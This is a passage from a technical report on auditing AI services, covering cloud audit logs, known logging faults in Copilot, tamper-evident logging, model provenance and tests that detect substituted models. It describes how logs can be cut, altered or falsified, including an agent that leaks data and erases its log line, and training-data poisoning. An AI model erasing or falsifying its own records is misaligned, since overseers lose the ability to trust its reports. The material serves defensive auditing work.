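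| Log | Default state | Content captured | Retention | Licence or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock management events | On | Caller, address, time, model | 90 days, or longer with a trail | Included |
| Bedrock data events, including model calls on the newer endpoint | Off | Caller, operation, filter decisions | Customer decides | Charge per event |
| Bedrock content log | Off | Prompts and answers, standard endpoint only | Customer decides | Storage charges |
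| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | On for most organisations | User, files opened, message numbers | 180 days by default | Included |
| Azure OpenAI resource logs | Off | Details of calls, without text | Customer decides | Storage charges |
| Vertex AI Admin Activity log | Always on | Changes to settings | 400 days | Included |
| Vertex AI Data Access log | Off | Caller, operation, time | 30 days by default | Charge by volume |
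| Vertex AI request-response log | Off | Prompts and answers, or a sample of them | Customer decides | Database charges |

None of the three companies keeps a searchable copy of the prompts to a customer's own application unless the customer asks for one. Where the table lists "customer decides", a thief with enough permissions may be able to shorten the retention period or delete the storage.

### Why detailed logs cost extra

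Much of the cost comes from volume. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of entries, and advises customers to consider how long they leave the logging on. Limiting that time is a problem for security, because customers can't predict when an attack will come.

Logging costs vary widely. AWS has long charged ten US cents per 100,000 data events, so a service with a million requests a day can record who made each one for about a dollar a day. Logging the text is more expensive, because a searchable log store has to process and index it. At an assumed 50 cents per gigabyte, logging the previous section's chatbot, which produces 8 gigabytes a day, would cost $4 a day, and logging the agent, which produces 2 terabytes, would cost $1,000. Plain file storage costs much less but is slower to search. So a company that can't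 afford to log the text can usually still afford to record every call.

Providers also charge for detailed logs because customers will pay for them, and an attack on Microsoft's email service in 2023 made this a political issue. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens that the mail servers accepted. In May and June they read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

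The State Department discovered the theft in June because its staff had written an alarm for unusual entries in a log that recorded each time someone opened items in a mailbox. The log was included in Microsoft's most expensive government licence, which the department paid for. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the attack, found that customers without the premium service could not see this log. The same hackers could have entered mailboxes at an agency with a cheaper licence without the agency being able to detect them.

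After criticism from officials and members of Congress, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would add this log and others to its standard service and keep standard audit records for 180 days instead of 90. US federal agencies had the wider logs by February 2024. Copilot's current 180-day retention period for audit records dates from that decision. Microsoft's own records were also incomplete. The company could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and said that because of its retention policies it had no logs showing the theft.

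Microsoft has since brought back a paid tier, this time for agents. The free part of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, includes an inventory of agents, basic usage figures and controls such as blocking an agent. Threat detection, advanced usage analytics and data security controls require a licence. *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) also lists tools for hunting threats and investigating what agents did as paid features, and gives the price as $15 per user per month, or $99 as part of the larger Microsoft 365 E7 package. A business that buys Agent 365 separately must generally also have Microsoft's E5 licence or equivalent security add-ons.

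Licensing every employee at an insurer with 2,000 staff would cost $360,000 a year, but the insurer might need far fewer licences. For an agent that works under its own identity, such as the policyholders' assistant, Microsoft requires a licence only for the employee who owns, sponsors or manages it, and one licensed employee can manage any number of agents. The price therefore doesn't rise with the volume of logs, which suggests that Microsoft is charging for a product tier and not mainly for storage. AWS and Google charge by use for the logs in the table and don't require a licence for each employee.

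The FAQ is unclear about whether audit logs of agent activity require an Agent 365 licence, which is the point that matters most to an investigator. It lists "Audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" both among the features that come with any Microsoft cloud subscription and among those that require the licence. A customer can find out only by asking Microsoft in writing or by running an agent for an unlicensed user and looking for the record.

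*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists settings that administrators still have to change in Defender, Microsoft's threat detection product, after buying the licence. One, "prompt evidence collection", gives security staff excerpts of what users wrote to an agent, with sensitive details removed. If an agent was built outside Microsoft's tools, its developer must add a telemetry component before security staff can follow its activity. In November 2026 Microsoft began to show agents from Bedrock, Vertex AI and Anthropic in Defender's list of agents, as a preview. These entries include risk assessments and security recommendations, according to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026). The insurer could use them to find an agent with too many permissions before an attack, but they do not log what the agent did.

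### When the log itself fails

A customer with the right licence and settings can still lack records, because the provider's logging can have faults. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that the audit log sometimes failed to record that Microsoft 365 Copilot had opened a file it summarised. An employee who wanted to take confidential documents to a new job at a competitor could have read them this way without leaving the usual evidence. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the company came across the fault while testing a product of its own that relied on the log.

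Korman reported the fault to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour changed on 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft also declined to give the fault a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of security flaws that many companies check every day. In 2024 it had promised to issue these numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, but the promise didn't cover flaws rated only "important". heise's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The fault therefore existed for at least a year, and an attacker could have learned of it from a public talk while most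 customers were unaware of it.

Korman concludes that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. That may be right, but nobody outside Microsoft can check it, because Microsoft has not published how many records are missing. If a file leaked during that period, the lack of a Copilot record does not show that Copilot never accessed the file. Customers had no way to learn of the fault from Microsoft unless a contract obliged it to report such problems.

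Even when Copilot logging works, a file that Copilot opens for a user appears in the log under a Copilot record instead of the ordinary file-access record. An investigator who searches only for ordinary file access will wrongly conclude that nobody opened the file.

A few weeks after Korman's discovery, the monitoring company Datadog found a different gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 the audit log omitted four administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation described as logged by default:

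- changing how an agent checks its users' identity;
- changing the settings of the agent's conversation log;
- sharing the agent with other employees;
- publishing a new version.

Anyone with editing rights could therefore have opened an internal agent to the public and turned off its conversation log without the security team having a record of either change. Copilot's ordinary interaction records would not have helped, because they are created only when the user is signed in. The best substitute was the record of who had signed in to Copilot Studio during those weeks, which narrows the list of suspects but does not show what any of them did.

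Microsoft also rated this fault "important" and repaired it by 5 October. Datadog confirmed the repair on 15 October, but when it repeated the test in November, two of the four actions were missing again. Microsoft promised another fix for January 2026. After that date, Datadog still found records that appeared only intermittently, and in March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The dispute was unresolved when Knowles published. The case shows that a customer can infer little from a provider's statement that it has fixed a log.

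### Testing a log

Both faults came to light because someone performed an action and then looked for the record. Any customer can do the same, with no special access:

1. Choose an action that the provider's documentation describes as logged, and write down which record it should produce.
2. Perform the action from a known account, note the exact time, and include a harmless unique phrase if the log is supposed to capture text.
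3. Wait for the provider's normal delay. Datadog looked after 30 minutes and again after 24 hours, since some records arrive late.
4. Search for the record and check its fields, including the user, the time and the text.
5. Repeat the test after each change that the provider or the customer makes, and at regular intervals in between, because providers change cloud services without always announcing it.

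It helps to run a second action that should certainly appear in the log. *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, a customer's question on AWS's support forum, re:Post, describes sending almost the same short prompt to the same model through Bedrock's two endpoints. The prompt to the standard endpoint appeared in the content log, which ruled out a mistake in the customer's log settings. The prompt to the newer endpoint did not appear, although AWS billed the customer for that endpoint's usage, which ruled out a failed call.

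AWS replied that this was expected behaviour and suggested, among other things, using CloudTrail, where the calls "should still appear". According to AWS's documentation, they appear there only if the customer has turned on data events, a condition the customer would have needed one more test to discover.

The insurer could base its tests on the gaps described above. Its staff could send a prompt longer than 100 kilobytes, upload an image, call a model in a region the company doesn't normally use, retrieve a marked document, trigger a filter, and have the agent look up an invented policyholder. They should also turn the content log off and on again in a test account to check that doing so leaves a record, since a thief would probably do the same.

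One successful test is only weak evidence that a log has no intermittent faults. If a log loses one record in ten, a single test will pass 90% of the time, and testers need 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a gap. Tests can also miss a fault that affects only certain requests, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so testers should vary the wording and the type of file.

The insurer can also check the logs against real traffic. Its application can count its calls to the model, and each day's total can be compared with the number of entries in AWS's log and the tokens on the bill. If the application made 40,000 calls and the content log has 36,000 entries, the log is missing some calls, even if every deliberate test has passed. If the bill shows more usage than the application's calls would produce, someone else may be using the key. The comparison has to exclude the extra entries that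 CloudTrail writes for streamed answers.

The insurer should keep the dated results of its tests, including the failures. Microsoft (2025) announced that its audit log would begin recording administrators' management of Copilot agents, such as deploying or removing one, between late October and mid-November of that year. An investigator who searches the log for such an action from September 2025 will find nothing, even if one took place. The dated results let the investigator work out from which day an empty search is evidence that nothing happened.

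## Keeping logs from being altered or lost

The insurer's tests show whether its logs record what they should, but don't protect the logs afterwards. An intruder who controls the insurer's systems can edit them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents write their logs to a simple text file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. An agent that follows a hidden instruction could therefore leak a claim history and then erase the line that records the leak.

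Protecting a log involves three separate aims:

- Detecting alteration: an investigator can tell if someone changed a record after the system wrote it.
- Preventing deletion: the records still exist when the investigator needs them.
- Showing completeness: the log contains every event, including those that somebody would have preferred not to record.

An investigator can detect alterations with little computation by comparing a log with an earlier cryptographic fingerprint of it, and some kinds of storage prevent deletion. The hardest aim is to ensure that the log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no fingerprint, and only evidence from outside the log can reveal it.

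### Chaining records together

A hash chain makes each record's fingerprint depend on all the records before it. The logging program joins the previous hash to the new record and hashes the two together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Suppose the insurer's log has three records: customer 5519 signs in (r₁), the assistant looks up the claims of customer 5520 (r₂), and the assistant sends those claims to customer 5519 (r₃). The log stores h₁, h₂ and h₃ beside the records.

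An intruder now changes r₂ to read "5519", so that the customer appears to have received their own claims. An auditor who hashes h₁ and the altered record gets a different result from the stored h₂. If the intruder replaces h₂ as well, the mismatch moves to the next record, because the program calculated h₃ from the old h₂.

| What the intruder changes | Where the auditor finds a mismatch |
|---|---|
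| r₂ | Record 2 |
| r₂ and h₂ | Record 3 |
| r₂, h₂ and h₃ | Nowhere, unless someone else kept the old h₃ |

A plain hash chain offers little protection against an intruder who can rewrite all of it, because recalculating the hashes that follow an altered record is easy, even for a million records.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a way to detect changes to log entries written before an intruder broke in. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't reverse the hash to get earlier ones, so any older entry the intruder alters will lack a valid code. The trusted machine can recompute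 every key from the starting one and check the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that the method can't stop an intruder who controls the machine from logging whatever they want from then on. They also noted that cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but can't prevent the deletion, which requires write-once media such as a recordable disc or a paper printout.

Cutting off the end of a plain chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so the newest entries need particular care. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on an earlier system that stored its authentication codes unencrypted beside the entries. The intruder deletes the most recent entries and replaces the current code with an older one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the codes it stores.

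### Proving one record among a million

To prove that a record belongs to a hash chain, the log's holder has to supply everything between that record and the latest hash, which is a lot of data if the chain is long. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by arranging the hashes in pairs.

With eight records, the program hashes each record. It then hashes neighbouring hashes in pairs, reducing the eight hashes to four, then two, then a single one called the root. To prove that record 4 is in the log, the holder sends the verifier three hashes: one for record 3, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 8 together. The verifier hashes record 4, combines the result with the hash of record 3 and hashes the pair, then does the same with the other two hashes in turn. If the final hash equals the root, record 4 is in the log, because finding a different record that leads to the same root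 is computationally infeasible.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ records, or about a million, a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The insurer could prove to a court that one lookup is in its log without handing over the other million records. It should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that the recipient can't guess short neighbouring records from their hashes.

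*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applied the idea to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen one was present could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree. An auditor can also use the tree to verify that a newer version of the log contains the older version unchanged. If the eight-record log had four records yesterday, an auditor who kept yesterday's root needs only the hash for records 5 to 8, and checks that combining the two gives today's root.

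The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people. Each version would pass every check on its own, so users have to compare the roots they received. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents.

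Companies can also use these structures and still meet a duty to erase personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, the chain covers a fingerprint of each conversation, not the encrypted text, so the operator can later erase the text and the chain still verifies. The log then proves that a decision was made and what the outcome was, but nobody can read the conversation behind it.

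### Who should hold the latest hash

Everything above depends on a copy of the latest hash or root that the intruder can't reach. *aiAuthZ* states that if someone with full privileges rewrites the entire chain, only comparison with an outside copy will reveal it. The copy can be a single 32-byte hash, because that hash depends on every record before it.

CloudTrail has a version of this protection. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes each log file it delivers and every hour produces a signed list of those hashes, called a digest. Each digest also includes the signature of the previous one. An intruder in the insurer's account can't forge a digest because AWS holds the signing key. But AWS delivers the digests to the same storage as the logs, so an intruder with permission to delete files there may be able to remove both. The customer also has to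 check the logs against the digests, and Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log.

CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, so an investigator can tell such an hour from one whose logs someone deleted. If an intruder turns validation off, CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files it delivers until someone turns validation back on. The next digest has no link to an earlier one, which at least reveals the interruption. The digests list only CloudTrail's own log files, so the insurer has to protect Bedrock's content log by other means.

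| Protection | What it achieves | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Nobody can change or delete a record before a set date | False records, and a provider that doesn't enforce the lock |
| Separate account for logs | An intruder in the application's account can't reach stored records | An administrator with rights over both accounts |
| Outside witness that holds the latest hash | Reveals rewriting by anyone, including the log's owner | A dishonest witness, or loss of the records themselves |

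Amazon S3 offers write-once storage called Object Lock. In its stricter mode, even the account's owner can't delete a file before its retention period ends, except by closing the account. The lock also covers files that the insurer may later have to erase for privacy reasons, so the insurer should encrypt them with a key it can destroy. Keeping the log in a separate account is simpler and stops most attackers who steal the application's access key, but it doesn't help in a dispute where the other side suspects the insurer of changing its own log.

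For that dispute the insurer needs an outside witness, such as a time-stamping service, a public log or an auditor who receives the hash by email. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several options and prefer a public blockchain, because the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a time-stamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree. The insurer already has contracts with AWS and its software vendor, so it can probably name a witness in those contracts.

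The cost depends on how often the insurer deposits a hash, not on how many records the hash covers, so it need not be the deciding factor. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, one deposit costs about $6.90 on Ethereum's main network and a quarter of a US cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Hourly deposits would cost $165 a day on the main network and about six cents on the cheaper one. An intruder can rewrite records added since the last deposit without contradicting a deposited hash, so longer intervals leave more records exposed. If the insurer loses the log and has no copy, the witness can't restore it, and the deposited hash proves only that a log existed.

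### Measured costs for AI agents

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain deposits in a log of an agent's actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At a million records a day, the prototype would add about 27 seconds of computing time and 240 megabytes of storage daily. About one record in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the program had to build and sign a deposit, but a working system could send the deposits in the background.

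They also altered the log at ten positions to see which layer detected each attack. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last record, because no later record existed to expose the change. The hash chain and Merkle tree together detected them at all ten. When they forked the log into two histories that were each valid, only the outside deposit revealed the conflict.

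*AuditWeave* (2026) reports a similar speed for another prototype, about 44,600 chained records per second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times slower than adding an item to a list in memory, but a single model call usually takes tens of milliseconds or more. Both teams tested mainly artificial workloads, so the figures may not carry over to a busy service. Even if each record took ten times as long, the delay would be small compared with a model call, so speed would be a poor reason for an agent's operator to leave out tamper evidence.

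### What protected hardware can prove

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrators can read or change. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this a trusted execution environment and gives Intel's SGX and TDX as examples. The hardware can also produce a signed statement identifying the program inside, a process called remote attestation.

The processor hashes the logging program as it loads. The program then creates its own signing key inside the protected area, and the processor signs a statement containing the hash and the matching public key, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can then check that the hash matches a reviewed version of the program and that this program signed each record. If an administrator replaced the program with a version that skips certain events, the hash would be different.

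The auditor still has to know what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that an operator who keeps the code secret can prove that a particular program ran, but not that it is trustworthy. The survey describes one remedy, in which a language model inspects the secret code inside the protected hardware and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. The auditor must then trust that model, in addition to the chip's manufacturer. *Agent-OSI* (2026) adds that such hardware is still vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

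Attestation also doesn't establish that the program's inputs are true. If the application passes it a false claim number, the program will sign that number. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using protected hardware to run the gateway that connects an agent to its tools. This would make it harder for the operator to disable the logging unnoticed, but they haven't built it. The model the insurer uses runs on AWS's machines, so hardware on the insurer's side could prove which program logged the model's answer, but not which model produced it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that protected hardware is not enough by itself for agents that use a model hosted by another company.

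### Events that nobody recorded

Log entries can be lost even without an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that existing system loggers lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under heavy load, while Nitro lost almost none. A hash chain would not reveal this loss, because a chain built from the surviving entries would still verify.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company which says a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed, chained log passes every check and contains three such emails, but the mail gateway shows four. Zhao gives a short proof that better cryptography on the agent's log can't solve this. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails. In the second, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The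 log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. If the auditor decides that the company's statement is true, that verdict is wrong in the second history.

A single unapproved email in the gateway's log can disprove the company's statement if there is a complete list of approvals, but confirming the statement requires a record that would have captured every email. In Zhao's example, even the gateway's evidence is ambiguous because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. The company could resolve this ambiguity by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

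Numbering log records can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which separate programs observe model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegated tasks. Each observer numbers the events on its channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap. If an agent numbered its own events, it could omit one and give its number to the next. Events on channels without an observer still go undetected.

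A hash chain does not detect log entries that were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making the software falsify the log as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had not produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second log that the researchers kept outside the agent's software revealed the falsification each time.

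They also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One widely used agent, SWE-agent, had gaps in its log even though no one had tampered with it. When the model requested several tool calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of 28 runs in one set.

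The second log records both the traffic with the model and the programs and file changes on the machine. Comparing it with the agent's own log shows what the agent's software omitted or invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Both kinds of record were needed. When the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, the record of model traffic contained the same false result, but the record of running programs revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The second log took 2.78 times the storage of the agent's own log in the form the researchers used, and would need at least 1.08 times.

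Whoever runs the second log could falsify it too. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copies, so the insurer would need another record to check against. Its security team could run a gateway between the assistant and Bedrock, under an account that the assistant's developers can't use, and compare the gateway's log with the claims vendor's own record of queries.

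In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The claims vendor would then provide evidence that neither the assistant nor the insurer could forge. A vendor that colluded with the agent's operator could still issue false receipts or none, and an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, so the insurer would have to make them a condition of buying the service.

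## Establishing which model and which data a service runs on

Even with complete and unaltered logs, the insurer may not know which model produced an answer, because a log entry gives only the model's label. To connect that label to a file of weights, and the file to its training data, the insurer needs provenance records from the companies that made and handled the model. If those companies supply none, the insurer can still test the model's answers.

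### From training data to the running service

Each step in building an AI service can change its answers. A company usually starts by gathering text, much of it from the web, and training a model on it. The company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, and a customer or contractor may fine-tune it again. The host may quantise the weights (round them to save memory) before loading them onto its servers. Finally, the application connects the model to a document store.

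No single company can check all the data and weights that the insurer's assistant runs on. Anthropic chooses the training data and trains the weights, AWS loads a copy of them, and the insurer fills the document store. The insurer can keep a full record only of its own documents. Anthropic can fingerprint the weights file it hands over but can't check the copy that AWS runs.

The insurer can check more with an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose it also wants software to sort claims letters, and a contractor downloads an open model from Hugging Face, fine-tunes it on old letters and delivers the file. The insurer now has the weights, but it depends on the contractor and the original publisher to know how those weights were produced.

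A dataset's contents can change even before training begins. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domain names on such a list and change what later users download. They estimated that control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets would have cost $60. Including a hash with each address would let users detect the change, but the check would also reject harmless edits, such as a resized picture.

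### Signed model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the software works with models of any format and size. A specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.

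Signing software hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. The recipient hashes the files and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single weight, the check fails. The recipient must decide beforehand whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. It doesn't verify the training data, so a poisoned model can carry a valid signature if its publisher didn't know the data was poisoned. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original publisher's signature doesn't cover a model that a contractor has fine-tuned. The contractor has to sign the new files and record the hash of the original model. Whoever runs the model should verify the signature again when loading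 it, since someone could have replaced the files after the download.

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and later extend it to datasets. But signing remains uncommon even for ordinary software, so the contractor may find no signature on the model it downloads. The insurer using Claude on Bedrock receives no model file, so it has no signature to check.

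### Build records and component lists

A signature identifies a file but doesn't document how it was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for recording this. The build system records the source files, the instructions it ran and the hash of the result. At SLSA's first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build job, so that a developer can't forge the record.

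A company can treat training like a software build and record the hashes of the datasets, the training code, the starting model and the finished weights. Signing the record proves that a particular service claims to have run those steps on those inputs, but the auditor still has only the supplier's word that the inputs were clean. An auditor can often check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing the results, but repeating a large training run is too expensive and would rarely give identical weights. The auditor therefore has to trust the service that wrote the record.

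SLSA is well established for software, but the work on models is newer. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* reports both that SLSA reached "Graduated" status and that OpenSSF was launching a group on the provenance of models over their lifetime.

A bill of materials is a list of a system's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both now have fields for models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for these lists, including the model's hash, its producer, the model it was derived from and a signature by the list's author.

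The signature on a list proves who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who has the model can compare its hash with the one on the list. For everything else, the reader has to trust the list's author, who may not be the company that made the model. For example, an insurer could receive a correctly signed list in which a reseller has simply copied the maker's claims about training data.

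In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman measured how complete these lists are in practice. They ran OWASP's automatic list generator on the 97,940 public Hugging Face models, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. Every list had all the required fields, which cover little more than structure and identification, but the fields describing a model's limitations and responsible use were often weak or empty. The generator collects what the publisher has already written, so it can't supply missing facts. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

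These figures describe what publishers make available, not how many companies use component lists. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption remains limited because of low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping lists current.

Guidance from security agencies focuses on the data. On 22 May 2025 NSA (2025) announced *AI Data Security*, which it wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* lists the guidance's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

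The agencies recommend that companies hash and sign their datasets and record changes in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. A company that does this can prove when a dataset changed and which key was used to approve the change, but not that the data was sound when it arrived. The guidance is voluntary, and companies don't have to report whether they follow it, so its use is hard to measure.

### Testing a model through its interface

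A customer who sees only an interface doesn't get these records unless the provider shares them, but can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Comparing single answers is unreliable because hosts run the same model on different machines and software, which can change its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of the models. The hosts' answers still never matched theirs exactly.

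A two-sample test compares collections of answers instead. The tester puts the same questions to a trusted copy P and the suspect service Q many times, and calculates how far apart the two collections are:

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

S is the average similarity of two different answers, one from each of the named collections. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose the trusted copy answers CAT and CAR, and the service answers DOG and DOT. The two trusted answers match at two positions, and so do the service's two answers. Of the four mixed pairs, only CAT and DOT match, at one position, so the average across the four pairs is 0.25. D is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25, or 3.5.

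To judge whether 3.5 is large, the tester shuffles the answers into new groups and recalculates the value. The other two ways of pairing these four answers give −2.5 and −1, so the real grouping has the highest value. With only three groupings, the real one would rank highest by chance a third of the time. With hundreds of answers and 1,000 shuffles, a real value that almost none of the shuffled groupings reach is good evidence that the collections differ.

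In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test used 25 questions with an average of ten answers each, and it detected changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures.

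A host may fail because it quantised the model or implemented a setting incorrectly, so a failure doesn't prove fraud. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

Later tests need fewer or cheaper answers, or tolerate more of the variation that occurs in honest services. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models favour some options over others, and these preferences differ from one model to the next. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished 16 commercial and open models from one another. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models the researchers priced.

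*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tests which model a service runs on by asking it about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question every time, while other models give different ones. Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from its own earlier answers on 4.3% of 681 such questions. The service sold under that name on one reseller's platform differed from those earlier answers on 47.9%.

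*API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer per question but requires the claimed model's weights. The tester calculates how surprising each answer is to that model:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A host's settings shift all the answers' scores together, so the tester first adjusts for that shift. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with the counts from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

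| Test | Trusted copy needed | Questions sent per audit | What it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Weights or another trusted interface | About 250 | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Miao and colleagues | Trusted interface | 250 | More than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |
| Fang and colleagues | Trusted interface | 105 to 681 | All 155 substitutions in controlled tests, and 7 of 28 resold endpoints |
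| *API-TAIL* | Weights | 200 | A 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

The main difficulty is deciding how much honest variation to allow. When Fang and colleagues varied the instructions and settings around an unchanged model, Gao's test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while Fang's test raised none. *API-TAIL* adjusted Gao's test to accept honest variation, but the adjusted test never detected a 10% substitution. Miao and colleagues also found that small changes in settings could make their test reject the right model. If a test fails, the insurer should therefore ask the host about its settings before accusing it of anything.

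A service can also perform badly when its model passes an identity test, so an investigator who checks only identity can miss the problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Endpoints sold as GPT-5 at two of the resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three, yet its score on medical exam questions fell from 84% at Google to about 37% at the resellers. The cause of the drop is unknown.

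### How a dishonest host can escape notice

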